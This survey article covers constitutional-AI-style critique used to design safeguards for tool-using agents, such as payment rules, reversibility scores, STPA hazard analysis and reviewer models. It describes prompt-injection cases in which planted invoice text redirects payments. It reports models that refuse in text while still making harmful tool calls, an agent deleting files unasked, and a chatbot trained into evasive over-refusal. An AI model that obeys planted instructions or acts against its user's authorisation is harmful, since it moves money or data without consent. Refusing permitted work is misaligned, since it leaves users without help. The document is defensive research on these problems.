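# Using AI feedback guided by written principles to generate safeguards for tool-using agents

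## Agents, tools and the safeguards a model can propose

Language models now use software to read mail, edit files, run code and move money, as well as answering questions. Developers limit these systems with permission settings, rules and approval prompts, most of which people write by hand. In a newer approach, a developer gives a language model a list of principles written in ordinary language, and the model examines the system's tools against the list, critiques how they fall short and proposes restrictive settings. Researchers use the term AI feedback for judgements that a model makes in place of a person. The approach descends from constitutional AI, a training method in which a model critiques and revises its own answers using such a list, which developers often call a constitution. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, largely the work of Askell and Carlsmith, and one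 of its first requirements is that the models not undermine human oversight of AI.

### Agents and their tools

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by "using tools in a loop", a phrase Willison (2025) credits to Hannah Moran of Anthropic. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent that plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating these steps until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

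A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file or making a payment. The model only produces text, so it calls a tool by writing the tool's name and arguments (such as a recipient and an amount). Ordinary software then executes the call and returns the result as text. Most of the safeguards that matter here apply after the model proposes a call and before the software executes it.

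An agent's trajectory is the recorded sequence of its tool calls and their results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The distinction also matters for safety, because a payment that fails for lack of funds leaves the account unchanged, but the trajectory still records the attempt.

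A failure mode is a specific way in which a tool, or a combination of tools, can cause harm. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) advises developers to ask whether each failure mode can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether any control would detect or prevent it. "The agent forwards private mail to an address it found in another message" is specific enough for developers to answer these questions, while "the agent misuses email" is too vague. Some failure modes can occur without an attacker. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is asked to organise a user's files and deletes those it considers duplicates.

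Other failure modes depend on prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in content the agent reads in order to redirect it. The attack works because language models take in instructions and data as the same kind of text and have no formal way to tell them apart (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Their test suite, AgentDojo, consists of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with instructions planted in the data that the agent's tools return.

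A safeguard is anything that limits what an agent can do with its tools: a permission setting, a rule, a reviewer, or a sandbox (a closed-off environment where the agent's actions cannot affect anything outside it). The permission system in *Agentao* (2026) follows the common pattern of allowing each proposed tool call, prompting a person, or denying the call.

A conservative default is a starting setting that blocks a risky action, or asks first, until someone authorises it. One widely used example comes from the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. According to its blog (2026), a program should assume that a tool without labels can change things, may be destructive, is unsafe to repeat and is in contact with the outside world. The labels are only hints, so a dishonest provider can label a file-deleting tool as read-only and the protocol will not stop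 the deletion.

### One example in five steps

An office agent might have four tools: `read_email`, `send_email`, `delete_file` and `send_money`. To propose safeguards for it, a model can state the principle, critique the tools, name a failure mode, propose a default, and then test it.

The example uses a single principle, that irreversible actions need the user's explicit authorisation. Someone still has to decide what counts as irreversible. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores how reversible an action is, from 0 to 1. An action scores 1 if another tool can exactly undo it, even if undoing it depends on some condition, provided the condition holds at the time. An action that the agent can only compensate for, say by paying a cancellation fee, loses part of its score. An action that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0. A sequence of actions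 gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the policy tested in the paper refused anything below 0.80. For example, `delete_file` scores 1 if the system has a recycle bin and the file is still in it, while `send_email` scores 0. If the bank can recall a payment at a loss that the scale sets at 0.3, `send_money` scores 0.7 and the policy refuses it.

In the critique step, the model gets the principle and each tool's description, and writes down where they conflict. It might note that `send_money` accepts any payee from any source, and that `delete_file` doesn't record who requested the deletion. `read_email` changes nothing, but it brings in text written by strangers. Critiquing tools one at a time can miss the worst cases, because a tool's risk depends on what other tools the agent has. The Model Context Protocol blog cites Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure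 to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with both `read_email` and `send_email` has all three.

A tool-using agent fails when, asked only to summarize an inbox, it reads "payable today" in an emailed invoice and calls `send_money`. In a subtler failure, the user does ask the agent to pay a bill, but planted text replaces the payee's account with the attacker's. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking. A list of permitted tools gives no protection because the agent calls the expected tool with the expected amount, although the payee comes from a different source. *ActGov* (2026) notes that, in any tool call, a value may be benign when the user supplied it and malicious when the agent took it from an untrusted email.

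A model can propose a default rule that blocks any payment unless the user named the payee and the amount. Software needs this rule in a form it can check, and Li and colleagues express nearly the same rule that way. Their system permits `send_money` only if the payee and amount match the user's request and at least one authorised use remains. If the user asks to pay $100 to BillPay, `send_money(BillPay, 100)` goes through, but `send_money(Mallory, 100)` fails because the payee doesn't match. A second, identical payment to BillPay also fails because the first used up the only authorised use.

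The tester runs the agent with the default switched on, both in cases where the default should block an action and in cases where it should not. Anthropic warns that one-sided tests lead to one-sided optimisation, and a rule that blocked every payment would pass any test made up only of attacks. Harmless cases show whether the default also blocks payments the user wanted. Suppose the user told the agent in March to pay the rent every month. When the agent tries to pay in April, the default blocks the payment because the current request names no payee or amount. AgentDojo's banking suite contains a similar case, in which the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file, and the payee and amount are in the file rather than the request.

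A designer can loosen the rule. Anthropic lets users of Claude Code, its coding agent, grant lasting permission for routine tasks, and a standing authorisation to pay the rent, with a fixed payee and a maximum amount, would work the same way. For the bill in the file, Li and colleagues allow the payee to come from a source that the user designated. The agent can then pay the bill, but anyone who can alter the file can choose who gets the money.

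Safeguards can greatly reduce an agent's task performance. Kang and colleagues tested their reversibility check on six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task score rose in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and setting. Most of the smaller models improved on the airline tasks, but the score of one larger model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the shop tasks. Kang and colleagues note that the score does not directly measure prevented harm, so the gains are weaker evidence of improved safety than the losses are of reduced performance.

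### Writing rules and reviewing actions

The payment default is a model-written rule, which a model drafts before the agent runs and software then enforces. A model reviewer approves or blocks individual tool calls while the agent is running, using written criteria. The two fail in different ways, although both put a model's judgement between the agent and its tools and people often speak of them as one thing.

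A model that writes rules can work before any outside content arrives. In ToolFence it sees only the user's request and a trusted description of the tools, so a planted instruction cannot reach it. A person can read the rule before it takes effect, and the same call in the same circumstances always gets the same answer. However, the model has to foresee what the task will require. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a very simple version, in which the agent's own model picks the tools it will need before it reads any data. If asked to summarise some emails, for example, it can keep `read_email` and give up the rest. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. It cannot help when the choice of tools depends on what the agent finds along the way, or in the 17% of test cases where the tools needed for the task are also enough for the attack.

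A model reviewer can judge a step in context, even one that nobody foresaw. In *StepGuard* (2026), for example, a guard model judges each proposed step before the tool executes. But a reviewer adds delay to every call, its answers may vary, and it may have to read the same material that misled the agent. Debenedetti and colleagues refused to let a model score their tests because an injection that hijacked the agent might also hijack the evaluator.

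Many current systems combine checks run by code with checks run by a model. In ToolFence, software checks each call against the model-written rules, and a separate model reviews only the calls that no rule covers. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a compiler that, ahead of time, turns a company's policy into rules and checks. At run time, code tests whatever can be settled from the tool records, and a small decision model answers the questions that depend on the conversation. When a study reports a single success figure for such a hybrid, readers cannot tell from that figure alone which part was responsible.

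### Measuring a safeguard's errors

Suppose an agent proposes 200 tool calls during a test. Twenty are dangerous and 180 are harmless, and the safeguard sorts them as follows.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless calls | 9 | 171 | 180 |

The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that the safeguard lets through, here 2 of 20, or 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, here 9 of 180, or 5%. Recall is the share of dangerous actions that it blocks, here 90%, and is always 100% minus the false-negative rate. Precision is the share of blocked actions that were dangerous, here 18 of 27, or about 67%.

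Precision depends heavily on how common dangerous calls are. Suppose a safeguard blocks 90% of dangerous calls and 5% of harmless ones. If 20 dangerous calls sit among 9,980 harmless ones, as they might in everyday office use, the safeguard blocks 18 dangerous calls and 499 harmless ones, so its precision is about 3.5%. Its precision would be much higher on a test set full of attacks, so a figure from such a test is a poor guide to precision in daily use.

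Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with the safeguard in place. It can't be calculated from the false-positive rate alone, because it also depends on how the wrong blocks are spread across tasks. If the 180 harmless calls belong to 60 tasks of three calls each, and one blocked call makes a task fail, the nine wrong blocks could cause anywhere from three to nine tasks to fail. Utility would then be between 85% and 95%, assuming the agent would otherwise complete every task.

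Benchmarks such as AgentDojo usually report utility beside an attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. This differs from a safeguard's false-negative rate, which counts only dangerous actions that the agent attempts. A low attack success rate may therefore be due as much to the agent as to the safeguard. Li and colleagues found that 21.2% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against an agent built on Qwen3-max with no defence, so nearly four in five failed without a safeguard. With ToolFence, none succeeded, and utility on tasks without attacks fell from 66.3% to 64.3%.

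### Three kinds of human review

Comparisons between AI feedback and "human review" can refer to three quite different activities.

One safeguard is asking the user to approve the agent's actions. For example, before the agent calls `delete_file`, a dialog lists the files and the user clicks yes or no. Only the user knows what they wanted, but they have little time and see many such dialogs. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue. Microsoft recommends stricter approval for actions that are harder to reverse. It also recommends building the prompt's text from the underlying tool call, because an agent under an attacker's influence may describe a payment as something innocent.

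Annotators label recorded cases, usually for a study, following written instructions and with no stake in the result. Researchers often treat these labels as correct when scoring a model, but annotators disagree with each other. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators gave the same safe-or-unsafe label to 128 of 160 trajectories (80%). Individual annotators agreed with a model judge, GPT-5.4, 78.1% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement also depends on the question. Annotators for *AgentBoundary* (2026) gave identical scores for the risk of tool calls in 91.5% of comparisons, but for helpfulness in only 49.6%.

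Naming an agent's failure mode is harder than recognising that its behaviour is unsafe. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students with a background in agent safety labelled 50 unsafe trajectories, and their choice of failure mode matched the final label in 60% to 72% of cases. The best model scored 16.5% on the benchmark. The task is to choose a label from a fixed scheme after the harm has happened, which differs from predicting harm from a list of tools. The results are still a reason to check a model's diagnosis before basing a rule on it.

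Finally, experts write or check the rules. Kang and colleagues have a human curator record how each tool's effects can be undone, and their software ignores model-drafted entries until they have gone through a separate promotion step. They concede that curation does not guarantee correctness. An expert has more time for each decision than a user facing a dialog, but a mistake in a rule affects every call the rule covers.

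## Experiments on model critique guided by written principles

Researchers first tested critique guided by written principles on chatbots' answers, and later on agents' plans and tool calls. The chatbot experiments are much larger, and people judged many of the results. But those experiments measured whether text is harmless, which is different from measuring whether an action is harmless.

### How constitutional AI works

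In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless chatbot without human labels for harmful answers. They started with a model that had been trained on human feedback only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. Their constitution had 16 short principles, which they say they chose ad hoc.

In the first stage of training, the model corrects its own answers.

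1. **Draft.** The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. **Critique.** The researchers draw a principle at random and ask the model how its answer falls short of it. In the wifi example, the model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. **Revision.** The model rewrites the answer to remove the harm. Critique and revision then repeat with newly drawn principles, four times for each prompt.
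4. **Fine-tuning.** The researchers pair the original prompts with the revised answers and train a fresh model on the pairs. The critiques are absent from this data, so the new model learns to give the better answer straight away.

Bai and colleagues used 182,831 such prompts. People wrote 42,496 of them and a model wrote the rest. The training data also included answers to ordinary requests, to keep the model helpful.

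In the second stage, AI feedback takes the place of human judgements about harm. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model then reads the conversation, a randomly drawn principle and the two answers, labelled A and B, and has to choose the one that fits the principle better. The researchers record the log-probability that the feedback model gives to each option. If these are a and b, the label for answer A is

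`p(A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))`

and the label for B is the remainder. With log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1.9, for example, A gets 0.80 and B gets 0.20. Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1. When they asked the feedback model to reason in writing before it chose, it became almost certain of one option every time, and they got the best results by forcing the labels into the range from 0.4 to 0.6.

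A preference model, which gives any answer a numerical score, learns from these labels, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The preference model also learns from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so the process still uses human feedback.

### What the critiques contributed

To compare the finished chatbots, paid crowdworkers held conversations in which two models answered at every turn, and chose the answer they preferred. Across 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness, the chatbots trained on AI feedback were rated less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than those trained on human labels alone. Part of this advantage may come from the instructions given to the crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues told them to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply when both were harmless, whereas the human labels used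 to train the other chatbots were collected without that instruction and had probably rewarded evasion.

Bai and colleagues tested whether the critique step improved revisions. They compared revisions that followed a critique with revisions the model wrote directly, and scored both with a preference model trained on human feedback. Critiques improved the revisions of smaller models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. When the researchers read samples from their 52-billion-parameter model, they found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated.

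In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first critique is sound on the main point, and the first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks. The third critique faults the answer for not mentioning that theft is illegal, although it does. The fourth objects that discussing illegality may be too intense for young children, although no child appears in the conversation. The revisions all stay harmless because almost any rewrite of advice on shoplifting is an improvement.

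Such mistakes matter more when a model proposes safeguards. Its critique determines which tool to restrict and under what conditions, so an invented fault can lead to a restriction on something harmless, and a missed fault leaves a dangerous tool unrestricted.

### Wording the principles

The number of principles made little difference to harmlessness scores in the original experiments. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether one general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a list of specific ones. They phrased the general principle in nine ways and drew one for each comparison. The specific principles addressed five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation.

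In their most controlled comparison, Kundu and colleagues trained two preference models on the same questions and pairs of answers, changing only the principles used to label them. One model's labels were based on specific principles, and the other's on a general principle about the good of humanity. Both models were tested on labelled questions written by a language model. The specific principles did slightly better on average. The general principle came close on several traits, but for insistence on self-identity it favoured the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, perhaps because that trait has little obvious connection with the good of humanity. The general principle was also effective only in the largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters.

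Crowdworkers rated a chatbot trained on the general principle and human helpfulness labels nearly as harmless as one trained on the original constitution. A third chatbot, trained on the general principle without the helpfulness labels, became evasive as training went on. The crowdworkers, who were told to penalise evasion, marked it down, but an automatic harmfulness score rated it the safest of the three. That score measured only harmfulness, so it missed the evasion, just as testing a payment rule only on attacks would miss whether it blocks legitimate payments.

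*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied the phrasing of individual principles. The study gave a small model, Llama-3-8B, 185 principles and 1,800 conversations, each with two possible answers. The model's choices under these principles matched the answers people had preferred 57.8% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Positive principles ("choose the response that is most reliable") did better than negative ones ("choose the response that is least unreliable"), with an odds ratio of 1.27, which would raise a match rate of 55% to about 61%.

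The pattern reversed when they trained chatbots on the principles. Another instance of Llama-3-8B compared the trained chatbots' answers with those of an untrained baseline, one principle at a time. The trained chatbots did best on mostly negative principles (eight of the top ten) and worst on mostly positive ones (eight of the bottom ten). The negative principles at the top tended to be specific and the positive ones at the bottom abstract, so the phrasing may not be the cause. Averaged over all principles, the trained chatbots won only about 46% of the comparisons, a poor result for training meant to instil those principles.

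Kyrychenko and colleagues also cut a constitution of 58 principles to 15. They recorded which answer each principle favored in a set of conversations, grouped principles that tended to favor the same answers, and kept the least redundant and most stable ones. This method requires no human labels. On a standard test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's training), the chatbot trained on 15 principles scored 0.679, against 0.580 for the one trained on the full list and 0.447 for the baseline. It was slightly worse than the full-list chatbot at resisting misuse, scoring 0.688 against 0.700.

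In tests of code generation, *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models appeared to follow "use X" more easily than "do not use Y", probably because a prohibition requires the model to suppress a habit. Models complied with more than 99% of the constraints that matched their usual way of writing code, and noticeably less often with those that went against it. The apparent advantage of positive phrasing fits poorly with the success of negative principles in the trained chatbots, so a developer who writes principles for tools would do better to test several phrasings on the actual tools than to adopt either result as a rule.

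### From sentences to tool calls

A critic can usually find the harm in a harmful answer by reading the question and the answer, but a harmful tool call often looks harmless without its context. *TrustAgent* (Hua, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who urgently needs money and asks an agent to sell five bitcoin below the market price. The agent looks up the price, which is about $45,000, checks the balance and places a sell order at a price of zero. The user did ask to sell bitcoin, so the harm lies in the price set in the last call, and a critic can recognise it only by comparing that price with the one the agent looked up earlier.

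The order of calls also matters. Checking for drug interactions protects a patient only if it happens before the prescription. Hua and colleagues therefore counted both an agent's correct steps overall and how many of its steps matched a reference plan in order from the beginning.

Blocking an agent's call also leaves its task unfinished, or half finished if earlier calls have already taken effect, whereas a chatbot's user still gets an answer after a revision. The critic can propose a corrected call instead, but it then needs enough information to determine what that call should be. For the office agent with a `send_money` tool, that includes the right payee, which no general principle can supply.

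### Critics for plans and tool calls

Hua and colleagues made an early attempt to apply a constitution to agents. The most general part of their "agent constitution" was Asimov's laws of robotics, which they concede are too abstract to guide an agent in specific situations. The rest was specific rules for housekeeping, finance, medicine, food and chemistry, such as "Do not overdraw the account when sending money". They took these rules from published safety guides and from GPT-4 suggestions that people had checked.

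The system applies the constitution at three points. Before planning, fine-tuning trains the model on the regulations and examples of past criticism. During planning, a search program finds the five regulations most relevant to the next step and adds them to the prompt. After the agent proposes an action, a safety inspector built on GPT-4 decides whether each of these regulations is relevant and whether the action violates it. If the inspector finds a violation, it explains the problem and the agent revises its plan. If the agent keeps repeating the mistake, the process stops.

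Hua and colleagues tested model critique guided by written principles on 70 scenarios in which GPT-4 simulated the tools' results. GPT-4 also scored each trajectory for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Average safety scores rose for all four models tested in every domain, from 2.15 to 2.56 for GPT-4 and from 1.22 to 2.02 for GPT-3.5. Since GPT-4 was both inspector and judge, some of the gain may reflect the inspector steering agents toward behavior that GPT-4 scores highly.

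The researchers conclude that improving safety did not reduce helpfulness. Helpfulness rose on average, but in finance it fell for four of five models, and in housekeeping GPT-4's score fell from 1.90 to 1.24. Fine-tuning, which they could try only on GPT-3.5, made no significant difference.

They also tested the prompt and the inspector separately on the medical scenarios. For GPT-3.5, the prompt raised the safety score from 0.76 to 1.75, and the inspector raised it to 2.04. For GPT-4, putting regulations in the prompt raised the score from 2.65 to 2.94, but the score fell to 2.40 with the inspector alone. With only 70 scenarios spread over five domains, differences as small as GPT-4's could be due to chance. The large gain for GPT-3.5, the weaker model, is more credible, and it resembles Bai and colleagues' finding that critiques mainly helped smaller models.

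Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, ran a larger experiment. They work at Responsible AI Labs, which develops the system they tested. It scores text on eight dimensions, such as safety, privacy and accountability, and it can also review a proposed tool call together with its arguments, the user's request and the agent's reasoning. Three annotators agreed on a safe or unsafe label for each of 400 scenarios, so unlike Hua and colleagues' study this one had human labels as its standard. Four models went through every scenario under four conditions:

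- **No guardrail.** The agent's calls execute unchecked.
- **Text-only evaluation.** The system evaluates what the agent writes and uses the verdict to allow or stop the tool call.
- **Evaluation before each call.** The system evaluates the proposed call itself.
- **Evaluation with repair.** The system also returns its objection to the agent, which can revise its plan.

The table gives the rate of unsafe tool executions.

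| Condition | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Text-only evaluation | 7.2% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Evaluation before each call | 5.2% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| Evaluation with repair | 4.4% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 7.1% |

The full system reduced unsafe executions by a third compared with no guardrail, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). The experiment does not show that checking tool calls works better than checking text (p = 0.744), or that repair adds anything to the check (p = 0.614). Every model's rate is a multiple of 0.4%, which suggests that each was measured on 250 dangerous scenarios, or 1,000 in all. If so, there were 81 unsafe executions with the text check and 77 with the tool-call check.

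Unsafe executions fell by only about a third. The system did worst in system administration, where the rate fell from 21.5% to 16.5%. The system seems to interfere little with ordinary tasks. Verma and colleagues report false-positive rates of about 2% and task completion of 70% to 71% in all four conditions. One of their figures shows completion at 34% to 38%, so the actual rate is uncertain, but neither set of numbers shows a drop.

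Revising text with the same system had a larger drawback. When a separate model rewrote answers that had failed the evaluation, 96.9% of them then passed, but their usefulness, as judged by GPT-5.2, fell from 4.70 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. The system's own evaluator decided which answers passed, and Verma and colleagues have not yet compared its scores with expert judgement.

In regulated work, an agent can also hand the decision to a qualified person. Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI*, built a test harness for agents that answer questions about financial compliance. Its constitution has 16 principles drawn from the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, each with its own critique prompt. The agent can search the regulations, cite a provision, answer, or escalate to a human. The principles are meant to be used both in training, where a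 model scores answers against them, and at run time, where software enforces some of them. For example, one principle requires proper sourcing, so the software blocks any answer that cites no provision and escalates the question.

On 12 test questions with a simple, non-learning agent, the run-time rules reduced the rate of unsafe actions from 0.33 (four questions) to 0.08 (one question). They raised escalation recall, the share of questions needing a human that the agent handed over, from 0 to 0.67. Sarkar generated the labels from templates, without an expert, and used a simple heuristic in place of the model judge. The experiment therefore tested the run-time rules but not the quality of the 16 critiques.

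With a real language model as the agent, the rules never triggered an intervention. The model cited some provision every time it answered, and the software accepted the citation whether or not the provision supported the answer. Two runs of eight questions with nominally identical settings gave escalation recalls of 1.0 and 0.5. If a quarter of the questions called for escalation, as Sarkar's settings imply, that difference is one question. Sarkar presents this instability as the main finding and argues that pilots of this size cannot show whether a change in training helped.

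### Whether results on chat answers carry over

The large chatbot experiments are limited evidence about agents, because a model that gives harmless answers may still make harmful tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models and found that all of them sometimes refused a harmful request in writing while carrying it out through a tool call. Even with prompts that stressed safety, 219 such cases remained. Run-time rules reduced information leaks in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls.

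Verma and colleagues found only one such contradiction in 1,600 runs without a guardrail. They suggest that newer models may be more consistent, that their scenarios separated safe from unsafe more clearly, and that they defined a contradiction more strictly. Their agents still made many unsafe calls, nearly always without a written refusal. GPT-5.3 wrote fewer failing answers than GPT-5.2 (9.4% against 17.0%) but executed unsafe calls about twice as often. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, usually made no call when it refused in writing, which explains why the text-only check worked so well for it. How well a result from chat carries over to tool use therefore depends on the model.

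*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared refusals in chat with tool calls, using 2,304 prompts and five models. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to the safety of its calls. In some cases, models made unsafe calls for as many as 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Artificially restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, mostly by removing the call rather than making it safe. An intervention borrowed from chat can therefore reduce harm but leave the user's task undone.

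Training may carry over from chat to tool use better than refusal rates do. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that most of the alignment training for Claude 4 was chat-based human feedback without tool use, which the company says had been enough for models used mainly in chat but was not enough for agents with tools. In related work, though, Anthropic found that a dataset of chat conversations alone improved Claude's behaviour in a test where the model calls tools to deal with an ethical dilemma, which surprised the researchers. Model-written documents about Claude's constitution also helped, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Both accounts come from the models' developer and concern how an agent behaves after training. Finding the dangerous tools in an unfamiliar set is a separate skill, and good behaviour in chat is not evidence of it.

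## Tests in which a model searches an agent's tools for failures

The critics in the previous section judged plans and calls that an agent had already proposed. A model that audits tools starts with only a list of tools, so it has to think of the harmful calls itself. If it reports a failure that cannot happen, a tester can find that out by trying it. Failures that the model misses are much harder to notice because they leave the tester nothing to check.

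### AgentGuard's four phases

In *AGENTGUARD*, Chen and Cong (2025) had the agent's own model do the audit. They argue that this model is the most suitable because it already has descriptions of the tools, plans the calls in ordinary use and has permission to execute them. A separate program prompts it through the phases of the audit.

1. **Identify.** The model reviews what each tool can do, then lists workflows (sequences of tool calls) that would violate basic security principles. The prompt directs it towards workflows with several tools. Chen and Cong compare these to malware, where each system call looks harmless and the damage comes from the combination.
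2. **Confirm.** For each workflow, the model writes a test made up of specific calls and a check for the harmful result, and then executes it. For a coding agent, the check might be a few lines of code that look for changed files in a restricted directory.
3. **Constrain.** A model prompted as a security expert traces the harm to the calls that caused it and writes rules to block them.
4. **Re-test.** The system applies the rules and repeats the test. If the harmful result no longer occurs, the rules go into the final report as validated.

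For the office agent, the first phase might produce the sequence "read an invoice from an unknown sender, then pay it". The test would put such an invoice in a dummy mailbox, run the calls against a dummy bank account and check the balance. A rule meant to block the payment would pass the re-test if the balance stayed the same.

Chen and Cong built the system for a hackathon in 2024 and tried it on one coding agent, Aider, with one model, GPT-4o. The model refused to look for unsafe workflows until they changed the prompts. It then described workflows that relied on capabilities Aider had not listed, such as an SSH client (a program for logging in to other computers). Telling it not to invent things made no noticeable difference, but making it list the available tools and consider each one's capabilities before looking for dangers worked better.

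Most of the tests in the second phase ran without errors, but the rules were a bigger problem. Chen and Cong used SELinux, a Linux security system that labels files and processes and permits only the interactions its rules allow. GPT-4o's rules for simple cases often had correct syntax, but they tended to refer to labels that did not exist. If the prompt mentioned sensitive files, for example, GPT-4o wrote a rule for files labelled `sensitive_t`, although nobody had created that label. Error messages and explicit instructions to create the labels mostly failed to fix this. The system successfully applied and validated very few of the many rules GPT-4o wrote, and all of those used existing labels. Chen and Cong give no counts for any phase, so the experiment shows that the whole process can work at least occasionally, but not how often.

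A newer model might well write better SELinux rules, but some of AgentGuard's limits come from its design. The re-test repeats only the harmful workflow, so a rule that stopped the agent from writing any file would still pass. Executing a workflow also proves only that its calls have the stated effect. The model wrote those calls in response to a request for dangerous ones and might never make them in ordinary work.

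Chen and Cong also assume that the model has not been compromised and will reveal unsafe workflows rather than hide them. Any workflows it withheld would be missing from the report, and the later phases would not catch the omission because they examine only what the first phase found. A developer could use a different model for the search, but Chen and Cong object that a general model, without the agent's own instructions, may propose workflows the agent would never produce.

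### Hazard analysis as a structured critique

AgentGuard's first phase lets the model list any dangers it identifies. Safety engineers in fields such as aviation and self-driving vehicles use a stricter procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts use it to find accidents that can arise from how the parts of a system interact, even when every part works as designed. They model the system as a hierarchy of controllers, each directing something below it. In an agent, the language model is a controller and its tool calls are the control actions.

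In this analysis, a loss is an outcome that somebody wants to avoid, and a hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss. An unsafe control action is an action, or a failure to act, that produces a hazard, and a constraint is a requirement that prevents the unsafe control action. For each control action, the analyst considers four possibilities: the controller doesn't take the action when it should, takes it when it shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

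Suppose the loss is that the office agent's user loses money, and the hazard is that the payments made differ from those the user authorised. The analysis of `send_money` might then run as follows.

| Type of unsafe action | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fails to pay | The authorised rent payment does not go out, and the landlord charges a late fee | The agent must make each authorised payment by its due date or warn the user |
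| The agent pays when it should not | The payee comes from an invoice that a stranger emailed | The payee must come from the user or from a source the user designated |
| The agent pays in the wrong order | The agent pays a bill before checking whether the user has already paid it | A check of past payments must come before each new payment |
| The agent continues too long | The agent goes on paying rent after the tenancy has ended | Every standing authorisation must have an end date |

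The payment default described earlier covers only the second row. A critic that looks for harm in an agent's calls is likely to miss the failure in the first row, where the harm comes from a call the agent never makes. The third constraint needs a tool for looking up past payments, which the office agent doesn't have.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes how to get the first constraint by simply inverting the hazard, so that payments must match the user's authorisations. Further "if-then" constraints set out how the system should respond if the hazard occurs anyway. For instance, if an unauthorised payment goes out, the software should suspend `send_money` and alert the user.

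*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a short proposal, derives rules for tools from an adapted form of STPA. Its example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals the reason, although nobody has attacked the agent and each tool has worked as it should.

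Doshi and colleagues begin with the people the agent affects and what each of them values. The losses include a leak of private information, because the user values privacy, and a late update, because the other attendees value prompt notice. They derive requirements from these losses, and then specifications that software can check. One is that no email may contain data private to someone other than the recipient. Another is that one email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event.

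Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules into four tiers. The software blocks some sequences of calls, requires others, permits some without asking and refers the rest to the user. Most of the safeguards described so far only block calls or ask about them, so they could not enforce the second specification. To enforce the first, the software must know which data is private and which tools send data out. Doshi and colleagues would therefore require tool providers to supply this information as labels, which the Model Context Protocol treats as optional hints. If a label is uncertain, the user decides.

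As a first check, Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of the system and used a program to search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found a leak of private data without the rules, and found none with them. But the search covers only hazards that someone has already written down. They leave it to future work to measure how many risky interactions their process finds, and do not specify that a language model should do the analysis.

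Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, do give the analysis to a language model. Their software creates an empty entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each entry with an unsafe action or explain why none applies, so it can't skip a row of a table like the one above. However, the model writes the earlier steps freely, including the hazards and the list of controllers, so a tool it leaves out there never gets any entries.

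The results also depend on the model. Tetteh and colleagues used STPA to draw up 29 principles for AI tools that assist with safety analysis. They then had their tool analyse its own design using different pairs of models, and counted the principles that appeared in the output of at least one model in each pair. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 26, while a weaker pair recovered 15. The entries that the software creates therefore did not make up for weaker models.

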